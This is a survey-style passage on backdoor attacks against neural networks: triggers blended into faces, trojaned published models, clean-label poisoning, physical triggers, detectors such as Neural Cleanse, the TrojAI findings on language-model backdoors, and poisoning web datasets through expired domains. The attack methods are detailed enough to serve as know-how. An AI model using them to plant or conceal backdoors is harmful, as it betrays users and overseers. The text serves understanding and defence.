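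A pattern that works on anyone's face is more useful to an attacker. To make it hard to spot in the training data, the team blended a pattern k into each face x:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

If the pattern's weight in the blend is α = 0.2, a face pixel of 100 and a pattern pixel of 200 become 120. The attacker can use a faint pattern in training and a stronger one later, when there may be nobody inspecting the image. For glasses, the formula is applied only to the pixels that the glasses cover, so an image with α = 1 looks like a person wearing them.

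| Trigger | Poisoned images | α in training | α at use | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern over the whole picture | 115 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.7% |
| Random pattern over the whole picture | 115 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.4% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium | 57 | 0.2 | 1 | over 90% |
| Black-framed glasses, medium | 115 | 0.2 | 1 | 22.1% |
| Black-framed glasses, large | 57 | 0.2 | 1 | 7.3% |

Clean accuracy stayed above 97% in all of these tests. About 50 images were enough for the sunglasses, but the black frames needed roughly ten times as many. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

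The poisoning rate of 57 images out of 600,000 understates how often the trigger appeared with the target's name during training. The average person in the set had about 470 images, so 57 extra ones would make up about 11% of the target's. The network also trained on the same number of images of each person. So few poisoned images may be enough only when the attacker can concentrate them on one label.

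The team also tried real glasses on five friends, photographed from five angles each. For each test, they poisoned the training set with photographs of the other four wearing the glasses, plus digitally edited images. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned images, the attack worked in every photograph of two of the five people. For the other three, it fell short of 100% even with 200 images. Reading glasses worked less well. With 80 poisoned images, Chen and colleagues could say only that the attack worked in at least 20% of each person's photographs. Other glasses never set off the backdoor. Anybody can wear the glasses that trigger it, whereas Sharif and colleagues had to design frames for each wearer.

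Two simple checks did not find the poisoned images. Counting the images per person did not help because the counts were already very uneven. Removing the 5% of images furthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones.

Starting from a clean network protected against some triggers more than others. The team took VGG-Face, a published face recognition network, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data, the reverse of the Swedish test. The blended sunglasses then needed about ten times as many poisoned images, but the random pattern reached a 99.9% success rate with 11.

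### Altering a finished model

Companies and researchers often publish a trained network but keep the training data private. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, which first appeared as a technical report in 2017, showed how an attacker could add a backdoor to such a network anyway. The attacker needs the weights but none of the original data:

1. Choose a shape for the trigger, such as a small logo, and a neuron inside the network with strong connections to the layer before it.
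2. Adjust the colours inside the shape until they activate that neuron strongly. In one example, its value rose from 0.1 to 10.
3. Make substitute training data. For each person the network knows, start from an average face and change the pixels until the network names that person with high confidence.
4. Retrain the layers after the chosen neuron on these pictures, once with the correct name and once with the trigger and the target's name.

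The last step minimises the same two-part loss as ordinary poisoning, but on artificial pictures. These usually look nothing like the people they represent, yet training on them mostly preserves the network's answers on real faces. Smoothing the pictures with a total variation penalty, which Sharif and colleagues used for their glasses, raised accuracy on the original faces from 69.7% to 71.4%.

The trigger is partly an adversarial patch, since the attacker computes it from the network. The attacker loses some freedom to choose the trigger, but Liu and colleagues found that an arbitrary logo hardly worked. Such a logo affects many neurons slightly and none strongly, so making the network respond to it disturbs the network's other answers. When they looked for neurons that already responded to a given logo and strengthened those neurons' connections, the altered network was only 65% accurate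 on ordinary faces and 64% on faces with the logo.

The researchers also tried adding the trigger by incremental learning, a kind of retraining that changes the weights only slightly. The trigger then worked on 99% of faces from outside the original training data but on only 36% of faces in that data, because the small changes could not override what the network had already learned about those people.

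The full method worked much better. Across five networks, built for face recognition, speech recognition, age estimation, judging the attitude of a sentence, and driving, it raised the error rate on ordinary inputs by an average of 2.35 percentage points. The trigger produced the attacker's chosen result for 96.58% of inputs from the original data and 97.15% of inputs from other sources. The face trigger covered 7% of the picture and was mostly transparent. In the driving test, a roadside sign made a simulated car leave the road. The team ran the experiments on a laptop, and each attack took minutes to hours.

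These are digital tests, with the trigger stamped onto files or placed in a driving game. But they resolve one of the doubts about access by showing that an attacker with a copy of the weights doesn't have to influence the original training. The attacker still has to persuade somebody to use the altered copy.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

A stop sign labelled "speed limit" is an obvious mistake, so anyone who inspects the training data might find the poisoned images. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested how easily they could be found. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to measure the loss on each of 50,000 training images, 100 of which they had poisoned. About 20 of the roughly 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 on average.

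An attacker could avoid wrong labels by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, such as pictures of birds if the target is "bird", but this mostly fails. Even at what Tsipras and colleagues call 25% poisoning, the attack exceeded a 50% success rate for only one class.

With cross-entropy loss, the size of the correction that an image causes in training depends on 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the image's label. In the example with 50,000 images, 1 − p is 0.999 for a mislabelled image with p = 0.001. For a bird that the model already recognises with p = 0.95, it is 0.05, about a twentieth as much. The model can predict the label from the bird itself, so learning the trigger would reduce the loss very little.

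Their solution was to make the bird harder to recognise without making it look wrong to a person. One method uses a generative network G, which turns a list of numbers into a picture. The attacker finds lists z₁ and z₂ that reproduce a bird and, say, a frog, and generates a picture part of the way between them:

$$x' = G\big(\tau z_1 + (1-\tau) z_2\big)$$

When τ is 1, the result is the bird, and lowering it slightly adds some features of the frog. The other method applies an adversarial perturbation, which raises the loss of a separate, already trained model as far as a cap ε allows:

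$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; J(\theta, x', y)$$

This relies on transfer, because the attacker hopes the perturbation will also make the image harder for the developer's model to classify while it trains. In both cases the attacker then adds the trigger and keeps the label "bird". The bird's own features no longer predict the label well, so the model relies on the trigger instead. Tsipras and colleagues report that both methods produced working backdoors.

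An inspector might still notice a black and white square in the corner of several bird images. The team therefore made the trigger fainter by brightening or darkening the existing pixels rather than replacing them. They also repeated it in all four corners, because developers often flip and crop images during training, which could remove a trigger placed in only one corner.

The clean-label method weakens the objection about inspection, but it is harder to carry out. The attacker has to prepare each image carefully, and the team generally assumed an attacker who knows the model's structure and training procedure and has data similar to the developer's. Chen and colleagues' attacker needed none of this but used wrong labels.

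### What makes a fixed trigger succeed

These experiments found working triggers by trial and error. In 2023, Wang and colleagues studied which properties determine whether an attack succeeds. They considered a model with two classes and an attacker who adds the same trigger η to every poisoned input. They call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast as the error on clean inputs of a model trained only on clean data.

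For a simple loss such as the absolute error, and a large enough trigger, their upper limits on the two errors are

$$r_{clean} \le \frac{1}{1-\rho}\,\big(r + C h\big), \qquad r_{trigger} \le \frac{1}{\rho}\,\big(r + C h\big)$$

Here r is the model's ordinary error on data drawn from the same mix as its training set, and C is a constant. The term h measures how often clean inputs stray far from their class average in the direction of the trigger. If this happens often, the model will confuse clean inputs with triggered ones.

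At a poisoning rate of 1%, the first fraction is 1.01 and the second is 100, so the limit for clean inputs is almost the same as without poisoning, while the limit for triggered inputs is 100 times looser. An attack can still succeed when the limit is loose. Chen and colleagues succeeded with much lower rates, for which this formula guarantees very little. Wang and colleagues do not settle when an attack can work as the rate approaches zero.

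The other factors are the trigger's size and direction and the distribution of the clean data. A larger trigger makes h smaller, as does one that points in a direction in which clean inputs vary little. If clean inputs don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction will succeed. The toy classifier's fourth pixel and the dark corner of the MNIST digits are examples. Photographs probably have many such directions because neighbouring pixels depend on each other, which would explain how a trigger too faint for a person to see can still work.

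If the data follow a bell curve in every direction, the size of the trigger has to grow roughly as √(ln n), where n is the number of training images. Going from 50,000 images to 5 million would require a trigger only about 1.2 times as large.

The experiments agree with the theory on the trigger's magnitude. With a square patch as the trigger on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 out of 255 increased the attack's success rate from 87% to 99%. In a simulation with two-dimensional data, the attack worked best when the trigger pointed at right angles to the line between the two classes, the direction in which the data varied least.

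The theory applies most directly to triggers added to files. A sticker or a pair of sunglasses changes the pixels differently in every photograph, depending on distance, angle and light, so it is not a fixed η.

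## Everyday objects as triggers and the search for hidden backdoors

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) argued in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that most existing backdoors would be far less effective in front of a camera, because a real object looks different in every photograph.

### Moving the trigger by three pixels

Li and colleagues used Gu and colleagues' method to backdoor two networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide. The trigger was a black and grey square of 3 × 3 pixels in one corner. It worked on every image in exactly that position, but moving it by two or three pixels cut the success rate to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also lowered the rate sharply, while brightening them made little difference.

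If a small shift disables a trigger, users can protect themselves by shifting every image before the network classifies it. The team tried two ways of doing this, using a black and white square as the trigger. These are the results for one of the networks.

| Change to each image before classification | Clean accuracy | Success of the ordinary backdoor | Success of the improved backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
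| None | 91.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Flipped left to right | 91.0% | 1.1% | 100% |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels, with a black border added at random | 87.6% | 1.6% | 100% |

(Clean accuracy is for the network with the ordinary backdoor.)

The last column shows the team's remedy for the attacker, which is to flip, shrink and pad the poisoned images at random during training. The network then sees the trigger in many positions. If D_c is the clean data, D_p the poisoned data and t one random change from the range 𝒯, training now looks for weights θ that solve

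$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\text{average of } J(\theta, x, y) \text{ over } D_c \cup t(D_p)\Big]$$

EOT uses the same kind of average to find a pattern that fools a network, but here the network changes instead of the pattern.

Li and colleagues tested this by printing images that contained the trigger and photographing them from near and far. The ordinary backdoor failed and the improved one worked in every picture they published, but they published only a handful and gave no success rate.

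The objection is sound for a trigger that never moves during training, but the experiment probably exaggerates how often that happens. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), a longer version of the same work, explains that the team randomly shifted each training image, a routine step, before adding the trigger. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned files would shift the trigger along with the rest of the image, which would give the attacker part of the remedy without extra work.

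### Seven objects and ten faces

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) ran the first large test of real objects as triggers. They photographed ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects anyone can buy: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Of the 3,205 photographs, 535 showed none of the objects.

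The team assumed an attacker who could add photographs labelled with the wrong name to the training data but could not control the training. They took three published types of face recognition network and retrained the last layers to recognise the ten volunteers. During training they randomly flipped, rotated and shifted all the photographs, including the poisoned ones.

The table gives the success rate at a poisoning rate of 25%, followed by clean accuracy. Without a backdoor, all three networks were 99% to 100% accurate.

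| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% / 98% | 98% / 90% | 96% / 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 99% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 92% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 93% |
| White tape | 98% / 98% | 95% / 97% | 81% / 94% |
| Bandana | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 98% / 94% |
| Earrings | 69% / 92% | 58% / 89% | 85% / 63% |

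Six of the seven objects worked as triggers, which answers the general form of Li and colleagues' objection. Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, which is nearly true for VGG16. But on the other two networks, the dots and tattoos lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. A developer who expected 99% would probably investigate a result of 90%.

The team reported that the attack also required poisoning 15% to 25% of the training set, whereas Chen and colleagues had needed only dozens of poisoned images among 600,000. In a more realistic second experiment, the team mixed their ten volunteers with 65 public figures, poisoned only a quarter of the volunteers' data, and chose one of the public figures as the target. Sunglasses still worked 100% of the time, the bandana 98%, the tattoos 97% and 99%, the dots 85% and the tape 68%. In a few tests with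 up to 500 people, sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

An attacker can plant the backdoor without photographing anyone wearing the object. After a network was trained on ordinary photographs with sunglasses or a bandana edited in, the real objects set off the backdoor about as well as the edited ones. Blur, noise and compression did little to protect the network from these two triggers. The bandana also set off the backdoor in 95% of the faces that software cropped from new phone videos.

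### Why the earrings failed

The tattoos were about as small as the earrings, so size does not explain the difference. Wenger and colleagues suspected that the cause was position. A map of the image regions that influenced the network's answer showed that the network relied on the middle of the face, even when the person wore the earrings.

The researchers tested the effect of the trigger's position by editing the photographs. When they moved the earrings to the centre of the face, the attack's success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses down to the neck, it fell from 99% to 81%, and for the bandana it fell from 98% to 72%.

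On DenseNet, by contrast, sunglasses on the neck succeeded 100% of the time and the bandana 95%, but clean accuracy fell to 82% and 64%, respectively. Wenger and colleagues think that a network that can't use the trigger learns something else from the poisoned photographs, such as the wearers' facial features, and associates that with the target, so it also misidentifies people who aren't wearing anything unusual. A high success rate for an object worn off the face can therefore partly result from the network identifying people as the target too often.

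Everyday objects have another drawback for the attacker, because other people wear similar ones and can set off the backdoor by accident. The team photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, such as scarves, hats and masks. More than half set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. They set off the sunglasses backdoor only 20% of the time on average, and of 15 other pairs of sunglasses, only one ever did. But three of the volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, so the network had learned to tell glasses apart. When the team retrained the network without those three, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

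These accidents could make the owner suspicious long before the attacker uses the backdoor. An attacker can reduce them by also supplying correctly labelled photographs of people wearing similar objects. This helped with the bandana but didn't solve the problem.

### Poisoned photographs with nothing to see

Wenger and colleagues' poisoned photographs show one person in sunglasses under another person's name. Someone looking through the data could spot both the sunglasses and the wrong name. Dao, Le and colleagues removed both clues in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024). Their poisoned photographs show the target, the person to be impersonated, under the correct name and without the trigger. They differ from ordinary photographs only by a small perturbation. Once the system is in use, the network gives the target's name when one particular person, the source,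 puts on the sunglasses.

It is not obvious how photographs without sunglasses can teach a network anything about sunglasses. The most effective of the three methods the team tried, gradient matching, relies on the fact that training responds only to gradients:

1. Take photographs of the source in sunglasses and compute the gradient g_a that would train a network to call this person by the target's name. This is the change the attacker wants.
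2. Compute the gradient g_p that the poisoned photographs of the target produce under their correct name. This is the change that training will actually make.
3. Adjust the perturbation δ, within a cap ε, until the two gradients point in nearly the same direction.

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; 1 - \frac{g_p \cdot g_a}{\|g_p\|\,\|g_a\|}$$

Suppose a network has only two weights and g_a is (3, 4). If an unaltered photograph of the target gives (4, −3), which is at right angles to g_a, the formula gives 1. If a perturbation changes this to (4, 3), the formula gives 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, and ordinary training on the correctly labelled photograph moves the weights in almost the direction the attacker wants.

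The team collected 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers, with seven objects as triggers. The table gives the success rates for sunglasses on five random source-target pairs, with 10% of the target's photographs poisoned. For comparison, the second column gives the rates when the attacker only added photographs of the target in sunglasses.

| Pair | Target in real sunglasses | Gradient matching, cap 8/255 | Gradient matching, cap 16/255 |
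|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.5% | 98.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 0% | 48.9% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 0% | 21.8% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 51.4% | 97.8% |

Ten percent of one person's photographs was about 23 images, or roughly 1% of the training set. Wenger and colleagues needed far more, but their attack let anyone impersonate the target, while this one works only for a single person.

Dao and colleagues say that stronger perturbations leave clearly visible artefacts, so the last column overstates what a careful attacker could do. They partly overcame this with a penalty that favours smooth changes. On another pair, with the lower cap, the penalty raised the success rate from 51.9% to 97.8%.

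The attack is also less reliable than the last column suggests. On VGG16, even with the higher cap, it succeeded every time for two of the six pairs, 85% to 87% of the time for another two, and at most 6% of the time for the remaining two. In a test on animals, where a tennis ball was meant to make the network classify a cat as a fox or another animal, the best success rates were between 10% and 36%. The attacker also had the developer's clean training data and knew the network's structure, and the attack generally did worse when the structure was different.

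Earrings were again a poor trigger, with success rates of 10.8% and 1.6% on two pairs of people, compared with 71.1% and 97.8% for a fake beard. A hat worked 62.8% of the time on one pair and 19.7% on the other, so success depends on the people chosen as well as the object.

The first pair in the table shows why. The target often wore glasses that resembled the sunglasses, and Dao and colleagues found that sunglasses could make the network confuse two such people 26% of the time without any poisoning. Poisoning the network with 12 correctly labelled photographs of the target in sunglasses raised this to 75%. An attacker could look for targets who already wear something similar to the trigger in their ordinary photographs.

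Accidental activation remained a problem. When the trigger was a fake beard, similar objects worn by the source person activated the backdoor 50.8% of the time. Other people activated it 12.5% of the time when they wore the beard or something like it. A change to the attack reduced the rate for other people to 3.9% but hardly affected the rate for the source person.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

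Inspecting the training data may not reveal a backdoor, and many users never see that data. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to examine the trained network instead, based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a network identify every face as the same person should normally take a large change to each picture. If a small sticker is enough, somebody may have trained the network to respond to it.

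The method needs the network and a set of correctly labelled images. It searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern covers each pixel. An image x with the candidate trigger becomes

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1-m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

For each label in turn, the search then proceeds as follows:

1. Treat the label y_t as the possible target of a backdoor.
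2. Find the smallest trigger that sends images of everything else to that label, by minimising

$$J\big(\theta, A(x, m, \Delta), y_t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

3. Record the size |m|, which is the sum of all the numbers in the mask. For a solid patch, this is the number of pixels it covers.

The first term pushes the network towards the label and the second keeps the trigger small. The program adjusts λ as it runs so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the images.

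Once every label has a size, the program looks for one that is unusually small. It finds the median size, then the median distance from that median, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. Each label's anomaly index is

$$\text{index} = \frac{|\text{size} - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags any label whose index is above 2 and whose size is below the median.

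A hypothetical network recognizes seven people and has a backdoor for person G. The trigger is a small sticker in one version and a bandana in the other.

| Label | Smallest trigger found, sticker backdoor (pixels) | Smallest trigger found, bandana backdoor (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 |
| B | 95 | 95 |
| C | 100 | 100 |
| D | 105 | 105 |
| E | 110 | 110 |
| F | 120 | 120 |
| G (target) | 16 | 85 |

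Both columns have a median of 100 and a MAD of 10. G's index is 84/14.8 = 5.7 with the sticker, far above the threshold, but only 15/14.8 = 1.0 with the bandana, which looks ordinary. In this network, the method would flag only labels with a trigger smaller than about 70 pixels.

Neural Cleanse tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. The backdoored networks all had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean ones were all below 2. Four of the triggers were white squares that covered about 1% of the image. The other two triggers each covered 7%, but the search found patterns about a tenth to a sixth of their size that had the same effect. A large trigger is therefore hard to find only if most of it must be present to activate the backdoor.

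Even in this first test, the method raised false alarms. In one backdoored face recognition network with 1,283 labels, it correctly flagged the target but also flagged 23 others. The team argued that this was not a problem in practice because those labels really were easier to attack than the rest. Checking every label of that network took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and the team estimated that more complicated networks could take up to 17 days. A shortcut that drops unlikely labels early saved about three quarters of the time.

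Later tests found further problems with the method. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports that it becomes unstable when the trigger's size, shape or pattern varies. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can settle on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. The search can also find a nearly perfect trigger for a label that nobody has poisoned. In one case, the supposed trigger for the label "airplane" looked like an aeroplane.

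### Four defences and their assumptions

Wenger and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and three other published defences on their networks, leaving out the earring trigger. Neural Cleanse examines the network, two of the others look for poisoned images in the training data, and STRIP checks each image when the network is in use.

| Defence | What it assumes | What it found, by trigger |
|---|---|---|
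| Neural Cleanse | A small, specific change sends any image to the target | 0–60% of backdoored networks |
| Activation Clustering | Poisoned and clean images activate different neurons | 41–54% of poisoned photographs |
| Spectral Signatures | Poisoned images are statistical outliers inside the network | 41–45% of poisoned photographs |
| STRIP | The trigger still decides the answer after blending with another image | 11–41% of photographs with the trigger |

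Neural Cleanse found the dot stickers in 60% of networks, the tape in 30% and the sunglasses in 10%, but never the bandana or either tattoo. The bandana's size fits the invented example, but the tattoos were small, so size can't be the whole explanation. The method probably also missed the tattoos because it looks for one pattern at fixed pixels, while a tattoo's position and angle vary slightly between photographs. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues similarly argue that such searches miss triggers such as a change in the style of a whole image because they assume a static pattern of limited size.

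Activation Clustering did worse than its detection rate suggests, because it also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photographs. Wenger and colleagues found that faces with and without a trigger activated many of the same neurons. They think this is because real objects, unlike a block of random pixels, resemble things that the network already recognises in clean photographs. Removing the photographs that Spectral Signatures flagged and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by less than 2 percentage points.

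STRIP checks each incoming image for a trigger by blending it separately with several clean images. If the network's prediction stays the same across the blends, a trigger is probably causing it. A bright digital square remains visible after blending, but sunglasses fade into the other picture, so the predictions vary as they would for any face and STRIP misses the trigger.

The high poisoning rate may also have affected these results. With ten people and a rate of 25%, there would be about 140 poisoned photographs under the target's name and only about 43 genuine ones. Outlier detection is unlikely to work if most of the photographs with that name are poisoned. In the clean-label study, where the poisoned share was 10%, Spectral Signatures removed 97.3% of the poisoned photographs and the attack stopped working. It also removed about a fifth of the clean ones. Dao and colleagues ran this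 test on only one pair of people.

The other seven defences tested did not help. Activation Clustering removed 62% of the poisoned photographs, but the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time, apparently because a few well-made images are enough. STRIP caught none of the photographs with the trigger. Another method caught 79.6% of them but also rejected 65.3% of ordinary photographs.

### TrojAI and language models

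The largest organised effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. It began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Research teams wrote backdoor detectors, and test organisations led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on collections of trained models, some clean and some with backdoors. The detectors could not rely on access to the models' training data. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones included object detectors, malware classifiers and, from 2024, large language models.

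*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to finding backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, but in a large model the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, the approach used by Neural Cleanse, needs much more computing but was arguably more successful in the competition, especially as the models grew. Neural Cleanse is still used as a test, for example in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a new backdoor attack on image models.

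The programme also found that models develop weaknesses much like backdoors without any attacker. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass, for example, may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. They help explain the false alarms, because a search that finds an easy shortcut to a label can't show whether anyone planted it. An attacker could use the shortcut either way, so the alarm may still be useful, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a supplier has tampered with a model.

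A detector that worked on one kind of model often failed on another, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt it each time. Language models are the hardest case. Neural Cleanse can go through a classifier's labels one by one, but a language model has no short list of answers to check. Searching for the trigger is also harder because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly to see whether the result improves. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are 125 trillion possible three-item triggers. The trigger can also be an abstract idea or something about the conversation rather than a fixed phrase.

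Reese and colleagues conclude that defences for today's large language models lag behind the attacks, and that traditional detection methods are obsolete for these models and would take an impractical amount of computing. Some newer defences, such as Chain-of-Scrutiny, look for signs of a backdoor while the model is in use instead of scanning it beforehand. Safety training is not a reliable substitute for detection, because researchers have built language models with backdoors that survived it.

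Finding a backdoor does not necessarily solve the problem. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the repair step of Neural Cleanse cut the success rate of a simple square trigger from 100% to 0.6%, but on one of the two networks accuracy on clean images also fell, from 91.9% to 83.3%. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, since a repaired model may still contain part of the backdoor. Testing can't rule this out, because nobody can try every possible input to a large network. They recommend using several safeguards together, including checks on where data and models come from.

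## How poisoned data and altered models reach a victim

In most backdoor experiments, the researchers give themselves control of part of the training data, or of the whole training run, and measure what an attacker could do with it. These experiments don't test whether a real attacker could gain that control.

### The access objection

In *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) dispute the most common threat model, in which the attacker controls the training process, either because the victim has outsourced it or because the attacker has privileged access to the victim's systems. They call this "unreasonable to assume", since a company that let an outsider gain such access would have suffered a catastrophic security failure. They also dismiss Gu and colleagues' concern about dishonest training providers, arguing that few companies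 outsource their training and that a provider that planted backdoors would irreparably harm its own reputation.

They give no figures for how rare outsourcing is, and the point about reputation applies to a provider's management more than to a single employee or an intruder. But the core of the objection is sound, because an attacker who can rewrite a company's training run has already compromised the company, with or without a backdoor. They also object that nobody can lay a precise pattern over everything a camera sees. That applies to faint triggers that cover the whole image, but not to objects used as triggers, such as sunglasses or a Post-it note.

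Dawson and colleagues do accept that an attacker could gain access in one case, when a developer collects data from many people and one of them is malicious. An attacker can contribute data to a set the victim trains on, publish a finished model for the victim to download, or change the weights of a model the victim already runs. Only the last normally requires a break-in, so the access objection has to be judged separately for each route.

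One proposed defence for contributed data starts by recording who supplied what. The developer trains a separate classifier for each contributor, using that person's labelled images and everyone else's images without the labels, and the classifiers then vote. A trigger should fool only the classifier that learned from the attacker's labels. On German road signs carrying the trigger, accuracy rose from 0.5% for a backdoored network without the defence to 97.6% with it. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 12.3% to 93.4%.

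This works if the contributors are few and mostly honest. Someone who opened enough accounts could outvote the others, and a dataset scraped from millions of websites would need millions of classifiers.

### Images that change after someone lists them

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* whether an attacker could actually modify training data scraped from the web. They noted that hundreds of papers had assumed an attacker could modify the training set.

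Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion, each with a caption. Copying the images would take several hundred terabytes and raise copyright and privacy concerns, so anyone who trains on the dataset has to download them from their original websites, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then, the images may no longer match the captions in the list. When a domain registration lapses, whoever buys the domain controls what its old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address.

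They measured how much of each dataset was on expired domains and how much an attacker could have bought for $1,000. The last column gives lower bounds.

| Dataset | Released | Images on lapsed domains | Share for sale at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
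| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets were more exposed, but newer ones were also vulnerable. When the team checked COYO-700M on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already for sale at this price, because compiling the list had taken nearly a year. For at most $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the datasets, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

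Owning a domain is useless to an attacker if nobody still downloads the dataset. The team therefore bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned, using a strict definition of a download.

They also tested whether poisoning so small a share could do harm. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. This was a fortieth of the share that $60 would buy, but the images had to have suitable captions, and the domains hosting them would have cost an attacker $1,000. In 60% of their tests, the model gave one particular picture the wrong label they had chosen. Attacks meant to make a filter flag one particular picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time. These are errors on single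 pictures rather than backdoors, because there is no trigger that works on other images.

A second weakness is that developers train on copies of Wikipedia that Wikimedia makes on a published schedule. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but a copy preserves whatever was on the page at the time of copying. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could have altered the copies of 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expected blocked accounts and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these numbers.

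For image lists, the remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, hashes were added to six datasets. The team also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download program. However, of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Requiring a match would therefore discard 1.8 million available images, most of which had probably just been resized or saved in another format. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Hashes detect only changes made after an image was listed, so they don't protect against images that were already malicious.

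Wikipedia could defend against poisoning by copying articles in random order, or by holding each copy back until editors have had time to reverse malicious edits. They reverse about half of these edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

So for public image datasets, the access objection was wrong in 2023. The attacker didn't need to break in anywhere, only to buy domain names. (The team looked for signs that someone had already done this to two of the datasets and found none.)

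### Attackers who see only part of the data

A small share of the data is cheap, but it may not be enough. Experiments on image backdoors usually let the attacker choose which images to poison from the entire training set. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, call this unrealistic, because a developer typically mixes data from several sources, some of them private. (This Li is not the one who moved a trigger by three pixels.)

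One study tested existing attacks when the attacker was limited to a small number of images, to images of only some classes, or to images from a different source than the rest of the training set. Each restriction made the attacks considerably less successful, and the faint blended trigger of Chen and colleagues was affected most.

One proposed explanation is that a network uses every feature that helps predict the label. Suppose an attacker has only pictures of dogs, adds a yellow square to each and labels them "speed limit". The network can learn that a dog with a square means "speed limit", rather than that the square alone does. The square will then work less well on a picture of a cat. This problem doesn't arise in experiments where the attacker can poison images from every class.

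*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021) compared existing attacks and found that they were less effective under realistic conditions. Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) found the same for attacks on federated learning in production, where many devices jointly train one model without sharing their data.

Such criticism shows that published success rates are too high for a given attacker, but it doesn't show that the attacker must fail. Li and colleagues then used CLIP, a model of images and text, to weaken the ordinary features of the poisoned images and strengthen the trigger, which in some settings more than doubled the success of earlier methods. The restriction matters less when the data come from a public list of images, which the attacker can also read, than when a company adds private data the attacker has never seen.

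### A fixed number of documents

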